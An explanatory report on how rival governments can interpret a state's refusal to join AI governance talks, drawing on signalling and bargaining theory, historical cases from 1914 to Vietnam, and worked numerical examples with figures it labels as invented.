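# What Refusing to Engage in AI Talks Signals to Rival States

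## What counts as refusing to talk, and what could a rival infer from it?

In February 2026, about a third of the countries at a summit on military artificial intelligence (AI) in A Coruña, Spain, agreed to a declaration on how to govern the technology in warfare. China and the United States opted out, as Waldersee reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

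Since 2023, governments have met to discuss the risks of AI, including accidents, misuse and a race for better systems that leaves no time to test them. They have also declined meetings, set conditions for them, or attended without signing. A rival government has to guess why. The state that refuses may be determined to avoid limits on what it can do, it may believe that it is behind and would bargain badly, or it may not care much about the subject. The rival might speed up its own programme if it sees a determined opponent, press harder if it sees a weak one, and stop inviting an indifferent one. Political scientists treat this as a problem of signalling, which concerns how states learn about one another when each can hide its intentions and has reasons to lie about them.

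### Forms of refusal

In this report, a refusal is any deliberate failure to take full part in talks. The bluntest form is ignoring or declining an invitation. Other forms look more like participation. A government can accept on a condition that it knows the other side will dislike, or attend but keep the main subject off the agenda. It can send officials who have no authority to agree to anything. It can walk out halfway, or stay until the end and not sign, as most delegations did in A Coruña.

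*When Not to Negotiate*, a 2003 lecture by the Harvard law professor Mnookin, separates refusals by their purpose. Some are tactics by a party that means to talk in the end and wants a concession for attending. Others express a real preference for something else, such as walking away or using force. The two can look identical at the time. In late August 2026, China demanded that the United States prove its AI companies were under the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before the two countries held "substantive" AI talks. The demand came through a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It was not a flat refusal, since within four weeks the two governments had held an AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue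 on AI* (2026) reported.

Officials also differ on what counts as talking. Mnookin quotes an American counter-terrorism official who would talk to anybody about hostages but would not negotiate, because negotiating implies concessions. A former Spanish interior minister thought that any dialogue with Basque rebels would break his country's no-negotiation policy. AI diplomacy has the same ambiguity. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, described conversations with China on AI "at a technical level" and had nothing to announce. Those conversations could have been engagement or a polite downgrade, depending on what the technicians had permission to agree to, which outsiders rarely know.

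AI talks come in several kinds. Some are bilateral, like the US–China exchanges, which by November 2026 had grown to include a formal AI Dialogue and a channel for emergency incidents (Brookings, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, 2026). Others are general AI summits, which Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and which usually produce a joint declaration. A separate series covers military AI. These summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 before A Coruña, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 (Xinhua, *Global conference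 calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026).

A government can refuse one forum and attend another, so refusing a forum doesn't necessarily mean refusing to discuss AI. The United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against appointing the members of the UN panel, according to UN records. Newsday reported that the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, which is a complaint about the venue. American officials still discussed AI with China later that year. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel but says it is willing to continue bilateral talks too, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

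### Resolve, weakness, indifference

Resolve is a willingness to accept losses to get one's way in a dispute. A resolute state refuses to talk because it expects to do better by holding out. Mnookin's example is President George W. Bush, who gave the Taliban an ultimatum after the attacks of September 2001, declined to negotiate over its terms, and went to war. His refusal can be confidently read as resolve only because he went to war, since a bluffer could have refused in the same words.

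Weakness here means the refuser's belief that it would do badly in talks now because it is behind or exposed. A neutral analyst may assess its position differently. A state that expects to catch up in two years has a reason to put off any agreement that would freeze the present ranking.

Indifference means placing little value on the subject of the talks or on the risk they address. Mnookin gives a similar example of a department store that will not haggle over the price of a tie. The store refuses because bargaining over each of its about ten thousand daily sales would cost more than it could bring in, not because it has anything against the customer.

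These readings can all be true of one refusal. In May 1940 Winston Churchill turned down an invitation to negotiate with Mussolini, and through him with Hitler. France had nearly fallen and tens of thousands of British troops appeared to be trapped around Dunkirk, so Britain would have been bargaining from about as weak a position as it ever held. Churchill was also determined to fight on and, in Mnookin's account, feared that simply negotiating would wreck the morale he needed to do so. A rival could have correctly concluded from his refusal that Britain was both weak and resolute.

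A government can be both resolute and indifferent about AI, because the two attitudes may concern different things. It might be determined to lead in the technology but give little weight to the chance that an advanced system escapes its developers' control. Its refusal to discuss that chance would then show resolve about the race and indifference to the risk. A rival trying to judge whether the government cares therefore needs to consider the two separately.

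### Other explanations

Quite often the refuser's reason is none of the three. It may distrust the other side's motives. Mnookin asks whether there is a reliable partner at all, since even a deal that suits both sides is not worth pursuing with someone who would break it when nothing can enforce it. Suspicion can also fall on the invitation. The Chinese post of August 2026 called for a clear line between real security threats and "mere technological competition", which reads as a worry that American talk of safety is a way of holding China back. (The same post asked a price for talking, so it supports two explanations at once, and a rival cannot tell from the text which one mattered more in Beijing.)

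A government may refuse AI talks because of a dispute unrelated to AI. Governments cancel meetings to punish each other over tariffs, arms sales or territory, and canceling an AI meeting can serve that purpose as well as canceling any other. A milder case occurred in A Coruña, where several attendees and delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

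When a state refuses to talk, a rival can easily mistake concealment for weakness. Negotiators give information away, and Mnookin counts this as a direct disadvantage of negotiating because the other side can exploit what it has learned even if the talks fail. A state with a poor AI programme would like to hide how poor it is, but a state with an unexpectedly good one may also keep its experts at home to hide its progress. A rival cannot tell from the absence alone which kind of state it is facing.

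A state may also miss talks because its government is disorganised. Two ministries may each claim the subject, the official who handled it may have left, or no one may be able to speak for the companies that own the systems. Mnookin describes a property developer who would gladly bargain with the neighbours but finds no organisation with the power to bind them all. A foreign government trying to negotiate with a divided one is in much the same position. Strictly, a state that never got round to deciding has not refused anything, but its rival sees the same absence as if it had.

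### Signals and indices

With so many possible explanations, a rival needs a way to rank the evidence. The political scientist Robert Jervis offered one in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which distinguishes signals from indices. A signal is something a government says or does on purpose to shape what others think of it, and a dishonest government can send the same signal as an honest one. An index is evidence that observers trust because, according to Snyder in *Robert Jervis*, faking it would take too much sacrifice or it is too integral to the actor's make-up to fake. Snyder equates the pair with what scholars now call cheap talk, which requires no sacrifice from any sender, and costly signals, which one kind of state would send but another would find too burdensome to copy. The match is loose, because a government always directs a costly signal at someone but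 can reveal an index without noticing.

*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) opens with an example from March 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on their strategic nuclear weapons. President Nixon and his chief negotiator were trying to work out whether the Soviets were serious. The negotiator's evidence was that the Soviet delegation was drinking less and keeping more normal hours. This was useful evidence because presumably nobody in Moscow had ordered the delegation to drink less to impress the White House. Had the Soviets known that Nixon was following their behavior, they could have staged it, and an index is reliable only while the other side can't easily fake it.

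A refusal to discuss AI usually comes with both signals and indices. The announcement and its stated reasons are signals. The government's other conduct is closer to an index, including whether it still pays people to test its own systems for dangerous behaviour, whether it has put anyone in charge of AI diplomacy, and whether its scientists still meet foreign colleagues. A government that thought the subject wasn't worth discussing would be unlikely to fund a large testing office just for appearances. The rank of the person it sends to a meeting falls in between, because a government can send a minister for show, but its ministers are few and have limited time.

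### A worked example

A rival can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each explanation is after a refusal. The rival starts with a probability for each explanation (the prior), multiplies it by the chance that a state of that sort would have refused, and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the new probabilities (the posteriors) add up to one. Game theorists call each sort of state a type, meaning a private characteristic the rival has to guess. Every number below is invented, and to keep the sums short, the example assumes each state has one main reason for its actions.

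| | Resolve | Weakness | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before any refusal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of refusing broad talks | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Belief after a refusal of broad talks | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Chance of refusing an incident hotline | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Belief after a refusal of the hotline | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.55 |

For broad talks, such as a negotiation over limits on the most advanced AI systems, the products are 0.24, 0.15 and 0.21. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. The rival learns almost nothing from the refusal because all three types were fairly likely to refuse. The resolute state wants no limits, the weak one would get bad terms, and the indifferent one has better uses for its diplomats.

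Suppose the same state refuses a hotline for AI incidents, which binds it to nothing and requires little more than a telephone and a duty officer. A resolute state gives up no freedom by accepting. A weak one might be slightly afraid of having to admit an accident. An indifferent one would probably not bother to accept. This time the products are 0.08, 0.09 and 0.21, the sum is 0.38, and the probability of indifference rises from 0.30 to 0.55. What a state refuses therefore matters as much as the fact that it refuses. On the same numbers, accepting the hotline would instead cut the probability of indifference to about 0.15.

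The rival's conclusion also depends on its prior beliefs, so two governments can reason correctly about the same event and still disagree. A rival that initially put the probability of resolve at 70 per cent, weakness at 20 per cent and indifference at 10 per cent would still put resolve at 52 per cent after the hotline refusal.

The table also leaves out the other explanations, which can change the result considerably. Suppose the rival assigns a prior probability of 0.20 to punishment over some other quarrel and scales down the three original priors in proportion. A state that is cutting contact as a punishment would probably cut the hotline too, so assume its chance of refusing is 0.80. The probability of indifference is then 0.36 and that of punishment 0.34, which is nearly a tie. To tell them apart, the rival would have to check whether the refuser had suspended its military or trade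 contacts in the same week.

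## Can a refusal reveal anything if refusing is cheap?

The worked example gave each type of state a fixed chance of refusing, but a real government chooses whether to refuse, knowing that its rival will draw conclusions. If refusing makes a state look determined, and looking determined wins concessions, then states with little determination will refuse too. A rival that expects this should learn nothing from the refusal.

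James Fearon analyzed this problem for threats of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his model, state A takes as much as it likes of something in dispute, such as territory, and state B then either accepts the loss or fights. A doesn't know how bad a war would be for B. Taking more leaves A better off if B gives way, but it also makes B more likely to fight. Fearon then lets B announce beforehand which interests it would fight for. If a tough announcement led A to take less, B would make one even if it would never fight, so A would have no reason to believe it. Unless A picks its demands at random, it demands the same amount whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

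Fearon's example is July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister truthfully told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing, and the German state secretary, Jagow, had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A refusal to talk can easily take the place of B's announcement, since a government can decline a meeting in one sentence. If its rival softened after every refusal, even a government with no determination would refuse.

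Fearon allows exceptions. States that deal with each other repeatedly may protect a reputation for honesty, and economists have shown that cheap talk can credibly convey a willingness to negotiate seriously. The second exception applies to refusals too, because if a rival can learn something from a state's agreement to talk, it must also be able to learn something from a refusal.

### What would make a refusal believable

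Fearon's main remedy is a costly signal. The honest sender need not suffer much, so long as a dishonest one would.

The table below uses invented numbers to apply this to a state deciding whether to refuse talks on limiting its AI programme. If the rival takes the refusal as a sign of resolve, it drops its demand for limits. That is worth 6 to a resolute state, 3 to a weak one that mainly wants to put off the bargaining, and 1 to an indifferent one. Each entry is that gain minus what the state loses by refusing. Attending is worth 0 to every type, so a state refuses when its entry is above 0. The last column uses the same starting beliefs as before, 0.40 for resolve and 0.30 each for weakness and indifference.

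| What refusing costs | Resolute | Weak | Indifferent | Rival's belief in resolve after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Lost trade worth 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.57 |
| Lost trade worth 4 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 1.00 |
| Lost warnings of AI accidents, worth 4 to states that worry about them and 0 to the indifferent one | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.57 |

When a state loses nothing by refusing, all three types refuse, so the rival learns nothing and its belief stays at 0.40. It has no new reason to drop its demand, and the states don't get the gains shown in that row. A trade loss of 2 stops the indifferent state from refusing but not the weak one. With any trade loss between 3 and 6, only the resolute state refuses, because the loss is larger than what the other two would gain by bluffing.

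The last row is a problem for AI because the refuser gives up only the safety benefits of the talks. An indifferent state doesn't value those benefits, so it refuses just as a resolute state would. The rival can rule out weakness but can't tell whether the refuser is determined or uninterested. A refusal that forfeits something every government wants, such as trade, is better evidence of resolve than one that forfeits only safety.

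The example also works only if the weak state values a delay less than the resolute state values winning. A state that is far behind might be desperate for two more years. If the delay were also worth 6 to the weak state, no trade loss would deter it from refusing without also deterring the resolute state.

### Four kinds of cost

Refusals can be costly in different ways. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies a signal's costs by whether the state incurs them now or later, and whether they depend on what it does afterwards.

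Sunk costs are incurred immediately and can't be recovered. A government would incur one if it refused talks that came with a one-time offer of trade concessions and the offer lapsed.

Installment costs fall due later, whether or not the state follows through. In Quek's example of a foreign nuclear base, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Refusing an AI incident channel is similar to the upkeep, because every month without a channel carries some risk that a rival will misread an accident. But the refusing state can stop running that risk by joining the channel, so the rival has to guess how long the refusal will last. Quek notes that when a sender can escape its installment costs, the signal may need some other commitment behind it to be believed.

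A state incurs reducible costs at once but recovers some of the value if it carries out its threat. Quek compares them to packing one's bags before threatening to move out after a quarrel. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States evacuated military families from its base at Guantanamo and ordered hospitals to prepare for casualties. Neither step would have helped much in battle, but both would have limited American losses in a war. Khrushchev received a report of the hospital order, among other intelligence, just before he proposed a settlement. The equivalent for an AI refusal might be building domestic chip factories before walking out, since the factories are worth most if the walkout leads to a trade cutoff.

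Contingent costs, which Fearon called tying hands, arise only if the state backs down. A leader who publicly vows never to negotiate incurs none while keeping the vow, but may face audience costs at home for breaking it.

A refusal can therefore involve any of the four, but a bare refusal may involve almost none. A government that quietly skips a meeting from which it expected little has given up nothing and made no promise it could break.

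Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over some territory, and that the threat carried one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
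|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Contingent | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

Small costs made a threat more believable only when they were reducible. For sunk, installment and contingent costs, the ratings at cost levels 0 and 2 did not differ significantly. High sunk and contingent costs did make threats more believable, but the evidence for high installment costs was weak. A government that gives up a little to make its refusal look serious may therefore be no more believable. Fearon had suggested that a small signal can even make its sender look less resolved, because a resolved state would have sent a larger one.

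The participants were members of the public judging imaginary countries and threats of war, so the results apply only loosely to refusals of AI talks. The ratings for free threats also ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments, although a free threat is the same thing in each. The wording evidently affected the answers, so comparing ratings along a row is safer than comparing them down a column.

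In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 per cent of respondents found even the threat that cost nothing to make credible. They may have been too trusting, but game theorists have found conditions in which it is reasonable to believe such a signal.

### When free signals still inform

In 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, in private and as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. It had moved no troops and made no public promise, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) explains that the message was convincing because, if Russia believed it, Russia might have taken offense and allied with France, Germany's chief rival. Germany would not have taken that risk if it had cared little about Austria.

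Trager's model has two players, a Deterrer that wants to prevent some action and a Target that wants to take it. Each knows its own costs of war but not the other's. The Deterrer moves first and can make a threat at no cost. The Target then decides whether to take the action and whether to prepare for conflict, for instance by arming or finding allies. Each side then decides whether to go to war. If preparations make no difference, the Target learns nothing useful from threats, as in Fearon's model. If preparations work, a threat might provoke the Target into arming and attacking. The least determined Deterrers would rather keep quiet than run that risk, so the Target can learn something from a threat.

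In Trager's numerical example, the Target initially sees a 14 per cent chance that the Deterrer would fight over the issue. The Deterrer makes a threat 46 per cent of the time, including every time it would fight. A threat raises the Target's estimate to 31 per cent, which is roughly 14 divided by 46. If the Deterrer makes no threat, the estimate falls to zero. The Target backs down after 66 per cent of threats and never backs down without one. More than two-thirds of the threats are bluffs, so even an informative signal can leave a rival with plenty of doubt.

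A threat reveals resolve only if the danger of a breach is moderate. Every state will make a threat that is unlikely to provoke much of a reaction. If the reaction would be too damaging, the most determined states stay quiet and strike by surprise. Trager gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. A warning would probably have led Iraq to ready its air defences, so Israel was better off hiding its resolve.

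A refusal of AI talks could work like one of Trager's threats if both governments understood that it might damage the whole relationship. The rival might respond by restricting exports, tightening its alliances or spending more on its own AI programme. An indifferent state would dislike those reactions too, since they extend well beyond AI, so this mechanism avoids the problem in the last row of the payoff table. The rival can't infer resolve from a refusal that both sides expect to have no consequences. Attendance doesn't prove low resolve either, because a very determined state may prefer to look accommodating while it prepares.

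Ramsay (2011), in *Cheap talk diplomacy, voluntary negotiations, and variable bargaining power*, models negotiation as a choice. Two states in a crisis first exchange messages that don't directly affect what either state gains or loses. They can then fight at once or bargain for a peaceful settlement. The bargaining may have several equilibria, which are outcomes that neither side could improve on by changing only its own behaviour. Ramsay shows that an equilibrium can exist in which the early messages reveal information, coordinate what the states do next and change the probability of war.

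This is closer to a government's decision about whether to accept an invitation, because bargaining is voluntary. It also suggests that a rival should interpret a refusal in light of what the two governments said to each other beforehand. But the result is only that such an equilibrium is possible, and the alternative to bargaining in the model is war. A government that turns down AI talks usually carries on as before, which is a much easier choice that many more types of state would make.

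Refusals that come with preconditions may reveal more than flat ones. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, Trager considers a state that can make a large demand or settle for a compromise. Stating a large demand does the state no harm in itself, but it may put the compromise out of reach. A less resolved state may be unwilling to take that risk, even when it controls whether a conflict starts. So a government that won't attend AI talks until its rival accepts strict audits shows some resolve if it could otherwise have had a deal it valued, whereas it risked nothing by asking if no deal was on offer.

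### Resolve and reassurance

The states in these models mostly want to look tougher than they are, but governments often want to persuade a rival that they are no threat. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that the two situations give states opposite reasons to lie, and that states find it harder to be believed when they are trying to reassure.

In coercive bargaining, the two sides know that they want different things and are trying to find out how far each would go to get its way, so a half-hearted state has a reason to pose as determined. In reassurance, one side is unsure whether the other's goals conflict with its own, and the other tries to convince it that they don't. A hostile state then has a reason to pose as friendly.

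Yoder distinguishes between the content of a state's goals, or how far its preferred outcome is from its rival's, and their intensity, or how much it cares. Goals are seriously incompatible only when they are both far apart and strongly held. Two governments might want very different rules for AI, but if neither cares enough to risk much over them, their goals are fairly compatible in practice.

A state has a reason to reassure a rival only if three conditions hold. The rival must be uncertain about the state's goals. Those goals must not be so hostile that the state would rather pursue them immediately. The rival must also be able to protect itself in a way that hurts the state. For example, a rival that fears how the state will use AI might stop selling it advanced chips. If the rival had no such protection, the state would do better to exaggerate its demands and hold out for concessions.

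#### Rising and declining states

When power is shifting, friendly behaviour by a rising state is hard to interpret. A rising state with hostile aims has a strong reason to cooperate while it is weak, because showing those aims early could provoke its rival into holding it back. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which worked within institutions led by the United States. American observers knew that a hostile China would have done the same until it was stronger. Likewise, when a rising state attends AI talks, its rival can't tell whether it came out of goodwill or to buy time.

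In coercive bargaining, a rising state that takes a tough position is easier to believe. It will become more willing to fight as it grows stronger, and if its resolve is weak, it has good reason to back down now and avoid a clash. Its refusal to talk can therefore be a fairly credible show of resolve. A declining state's toughness is also credible in the short run, because it wants to settle while it still has the advantage. That toughness reveals less about what the state will do later, but its rival may not mind, since the rival can make concessions now and ask for more when it is stronger.

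To apply this to AI, a government needs to judge which state is catching up with the other. The two sides may disagree, and a refusal meant to show a rising power's confidence could then look to the other side like stalling by a declining power.

#### Why honest states may fail to reassure

Yoder argues that a resolved state can often prove its resolve with little sacrifice. It can make a public commitment that would be damaging to break, and it loses nothing by doing so because it means to keep it. Even when it spends heavily on weapons, it expects to use them. A friendly state can seldom prove its friendliness so easily. If it cuts its forces or accepts limits that favour its rival, it becomes more vulnerable to that rival and to others. Supporting international institutions is also expensive, and a state may leave the work to richer countries even though it shares their aims. Yoder cites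 the United States of the late nineteenth century, whose protectionism left Britain unsure whether the Americans wanted an open world economy.

A government might stay out of AI talks without having any hostile plans. It may fear that limits would leave it exposed to a third country, or expect others to pay for the safety research. Its absence gives rivals no reassurance, but it is not proof of bad intentions.

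Yoder compares the two settings using the signals that scholars have identified in each, and accepts that how often states use each kind is an empirical question. The claim that states can easily prove resolve also relies heavily on audience costs. If those are weak in practice, the gap between the two settings is smaller than Yoder suggests.

#### Which issue is it about?

A rival trying to interpret an unfriendly act doesn't know what the sender wants on each issue or how much each issue matters to the sender. Yoder lists four possible motives for China's push into the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity. The same push could come from a China that mainly wanted the resources, which would give the United States little reason to worry, or from one that wanted to control the shipping, which would give it much more.

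In coercive bargaining, states have a reason to be honest about their priorities. Yoder bases this point on the model in Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, where two states bargain over two issues and each privately knows how much it values them. A state that says one issue matters more is believable because it gives up its chance of winning on the other, even though the statement itself carries no direct penalty. According to Yoder, the United States made its promise to stand firm over Berlin more credible in the 1960s by admitting that it would back down over Czechoslovakia.

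In reassurance, states have the opposite incentive. A state with hostile aims on an issue its rival cares about will give another reason for its behaviour. For example, Nazi Germany told the Allies in the 1930s that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans.

Suppose a government cancels AI talks and says the reason is arms sales to a neighbour. In an established bargaining relationship, that explanation deserves some belief, because the government is using its leverage on arms sales and giving up a chance to win something on AI. If the rival is still trying to work out whether the government has dangerous plans for AI, the explanation deserves much less belief, because a government with such plans would want to change the subject.

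#### One refusal, two meanings

A government might decline talks on limiting the most advanced AI systems and say that it will accept no limits on its own programme. If its rival already knew that the government opposed limits and was unsure only how strongly, the refusal could plausibly show resolve, especially if the government is gaining ground or has given up something valuable by staying away. But if the rival was trying to find out whether the government could be trusted with such systems, the same refusal fails to reassure it. The rival may then restrict chip sales or speed up its own work, even if the government only wanted better terms.

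A government can also be in both situations at once. Yoder cites Thomas Schelling's point that the threat "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. A government that refuses talks to get better terms likewise has to convince its rival that it would return to talks if it got those terms. If it names no terms, or the rival doubts that any would satisfy it, the rival has little reason to make an offer.

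## Why do states fear that agreeing to talk will look weak?

Refusing talks can hurt a government, but so can accepting them. In the first three years of the American war in Vietnam, the United States tried over 2,000 times to open talks with North Vietnam, which ignored or opposed every attempt. North Vietnam's premier worried that Washington would take any softer position as a sign of weakness. In *Talking to the Enemy*, Mastro and Siegel use the term "adverse inference" for a rival's conclusion that a state willing to talk is weaker than it seemed. They use two game-theoretic models to work out when fear of this inference keeps a state from talking.

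One way to classify states at war is by diplomatic posture. A state with an open posture is willing to talk directly to its enemy without preconditions, and any other state is closed. A government that communicates only through intermediaries counts as closed, because it can deny that it wanted to talk. A government that sets conditions for talks, as China did for AI talks in August 2026, also counts as closed until the other side meets them.

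### Why a small cost can stop talks

In the adverse inference model, states A and B are at war over something worth 1 in total. A is already willing to talk. B can refuse to talk, in which case the war continues, or agree to talk. If B agrees, A makes a single offer, and the war continues if B rejects it.

A wins the war with probability p. B can therefore expect 1 − p − c from fighting, where c is the harm the war does to B. A doesn't know c, only the range it falls in and how likely each value is. Opening talks reduces B's payoff by a further κ (kappa), which stands for any harm from looking weak, such as losing supporters or facing a more aggressive enemy.

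If κ is zero, states with high war costs open to talks and the others stay closed. A can therefore infer that B's costs are high if B opens, but this doesn't hurt B, because A makes the same offer it would have made if B had been forced to negotiate.

If κ is above zero, however, no state opens. Let p be 0.5, and suppose that B opens whenever its war costs are at least 0.10. A then has no reason to offer more than 0.40, which is what a state with costs of exactly 0.10 expects from fighting. If κ is 0.02, that state would get only 0.38 by talking, so it fights, as does every state with costs below 0.12. A then knows that any B that opens has costs of at least 0.12, and cuts its offer to 0.38. Now states with costs below 0.14 fight too. This continues until no state opens, however high its war costs. A smaller κ means more steps, but the result is the same.

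Under Proposition 1, if opening carries any penalty κ, B never opens unless it is so desperate that it would take the penalty and then accept any offer. If there is no penalty, B opens when its war costs are above a threshold. Mastro and Siegel assume that desperate states are rare in long wars, since they would have given in earlier.

The unravelling is complete because A makes the only offer and can keep whatever the two sides save by not fighting. Mastro and Siegel also examine the opposite case, in which B has all the bargaining power. Talks then become impossible only if κ passes a certain level, so a small fear of looking weak need not prevent them.

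### When the rival can escalate

The resilience model replaces κ with a decision by A. After seeing whether B opens, A can escalate the war at a cost of ν (nu). Escalation raises A's chance of winning from p to p′, but only if B lacks resilience, which is the ability to withstand added pressure without losing effectiveness. Two states might each lose 20 aircraft, but the one with helpful allies or a strong aircraft industry will recover better. Resilience differs from both power and determination, because many insurgents are resilient without being powerful, and a state can be determined to fight on without having the means.

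State B knows whether it is resilient, but state A does not. Before choosing its posture, B can signal resilience, for example by displaying military strength. Sending the signal lowers a fragile state's payoff by k but does not change a resilient state's payoff. A then compares what it would lose by escalating with the expected gain, which is (p′ − p) multiplied by the probability that B is fragile.

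Suppose p is 0.5 and p′ is 0.7. There is a 50 per cent chance that B finds war expensive. The probability that B is resilient is 0.4 if it does and 0.8 if it does not, so before B acts, A believes that B is resilient with probability 0.6. If B would open talks only if it found war expensive, A's belief falls to 0.4 when B opens talks.

| Cost of escalating (ν) | A's belief that B is resilient | A's expected gain from escalating | What A does |
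|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.6, before B chooses | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | Holds back |
| 0.10 | 0.4, after B opens | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | Escalates |
| 0.15 | 0.4, after B opens | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | Holds back |

If the penalty for escalating is 0.10, A escalates whenever it puts the probability that B is resilient below 0.5, so B triggers escalation by agreeing to talk. A fragile B may therefore refuse to talk even if it badly wants peace. If the penalty is 0.15, A escalates only when it puts that probability below 0.25, and B can talk safely.

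According to Proposition 2, a fragile state can be open to talks in two situations. In the first, shown in the last row, escalation would hurt A too much to be worthwhile, even after A concludes that the state is fragile. In the second, faking the signal of resilience isn't worthwhile for a fragile state, which in this example requires k to be at least 0.2. Resilient states send the signal, so A can tell that any state that doesn't send it is fragile. A escalates against that state whether or not it talks, so talking does it no further harm. Mastro and Siegel suggest that this may be why talks began within a month or two in seven wars since 1945, including the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and the Kargil War of 1999.

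Under the model, a state that refuses to talk may be strong enough to do without a deal, or it may need one but be too vulnerable to ask. This makes a refusal hard for a rival to interpret.

### How often states at war refuse to talk

Mastro and Siegel find that in almost 60 per cent of interstate wars since the Second World War, the two sides never held direct talks. In about half of those wars, both sides refused.

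In *Words of War* (2025), the political scientist Eric Min includes talks through a mediator in his definition of negotiation. Across 92 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, he finds negotiations on only 17 per cent of the days of fighting. The share rose from 11 per cent in wars before 1945 to 28 per cent in later ones, largely because of third parties, which brought about 23 per cent of the rounds of talks before 1945 and 67 per cent afterwards.

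Silence alone doesn't prove that governments were afraid of looking weak. Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870 without any negotiations, which Min attributes to the belief that the other side would not keep an agreement. The timing of talks is better evidence of this fear. Before 1945, talks became more likely when one side had clearly been winning recent battles. Min argues that the losing state's weakness was already obvious, so it had none left to hide, while the winner didn't have to worry about appearing weak.

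Min finds no statistically significant link between recent battles and the start of talks in wars after 1945. The United Nations and other mediators now press states to negotiate. A government can therefore say it agreed to talk out of respect for the international community, so its enemy can't conclude much about its strength.

### North Vietnam and India

Hanoi's internal documents show that its leaders expected to negotiate eventually but thought 1966 was too early. American ground troops in Vietnam had increased from 16,300 at the end of 1963 to over 400,000 by the end of 1966. Hanoi's leaders reasoned that if they agreed to talk under that pressure, Washington would conclude that the pressure was working and add more. They had reason to think so, because American supporters of diplomacy were discussing how to combine it with military pressure to make coercion more effective.

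In January 1968, North Vietnamese and allied forces launched the Tet Offensive, attacking 36 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals. They soon lost most of what they had taken, and the popular uprising Hanoi hoped for never came. But American leaders had told the public that the communists were nearly finished, and the scale of the attack showed they were not. On 31 March, President Johnson restricted the bombing of the North and announced that he would not run for re-election. Hanoi agreed to talks in April, although Johnson had not met its demand for an unconditional end to the bombing. American diplomats in Washington and Saigon, the military chiefs and their commanders in the field all rejected the idea that Hanoi had agreed because it was weak.

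Mastro and Siegel treat Tet as the signal of resilience and Johnson's speech as evidence that the United States could no longer sustain an escalation. Their effects are hard to separate because the two events were only two months apart. But Hanoi remained closed to talks in the weeks after Tet and became open to them only after the speech, which suggests that the signal of resilience may not have been enough by itself.

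China was open to talks throughout its war with India in October and November 1962. Before attacking, it had judged that India had little ability to escalate, so looking eager carried little risk. India, by contrast, kept its preconditions for talks even after China declared a unilateral ceasefire and returned Indian prisoners. Mastro and Siegel argue that Indian leaders felt they had not yet shown resilience in the fighting, and that China's generosity made accepting talks more degrading.

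Min instead describes India as using diplomacy to gain time. In this account, India spent weeks asking for technical clarifications of an earlier Chinese proposal, then resumed fighting in mid-November with remobilised troops. China would have needed to know which account was right, because a concession meant to reassure a frightened government would only help one that was stalling.

### Talks as a way to gain time

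Min calls negotiations insincere when at least one side uses them for something other than reaching an agreement, usually to deflect blame or rearm. During the Falklands War of 1982, the United States and the United Nations pressed Britain and Argentina to talk while British reinforcements crossed the Atlantic.

Since nobody can observe intentions directly, Min compares talks that the warring states sought themselves with talks that outsiders pushed them into. The war ended in 34 per cent of the self-initiated talks and 15 per cent of the others. Min finds that about half of mediators' attempts since 1945 came in the first third of a war, before anyone could know that it was hopeless, which counts against the explanation that mediators chose the most hopeless wars. Min also reports that after talks failed, the fighting tended to shift in favour of the state that had been attacked, which is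 consistent with that state having used the pause to mobilise.

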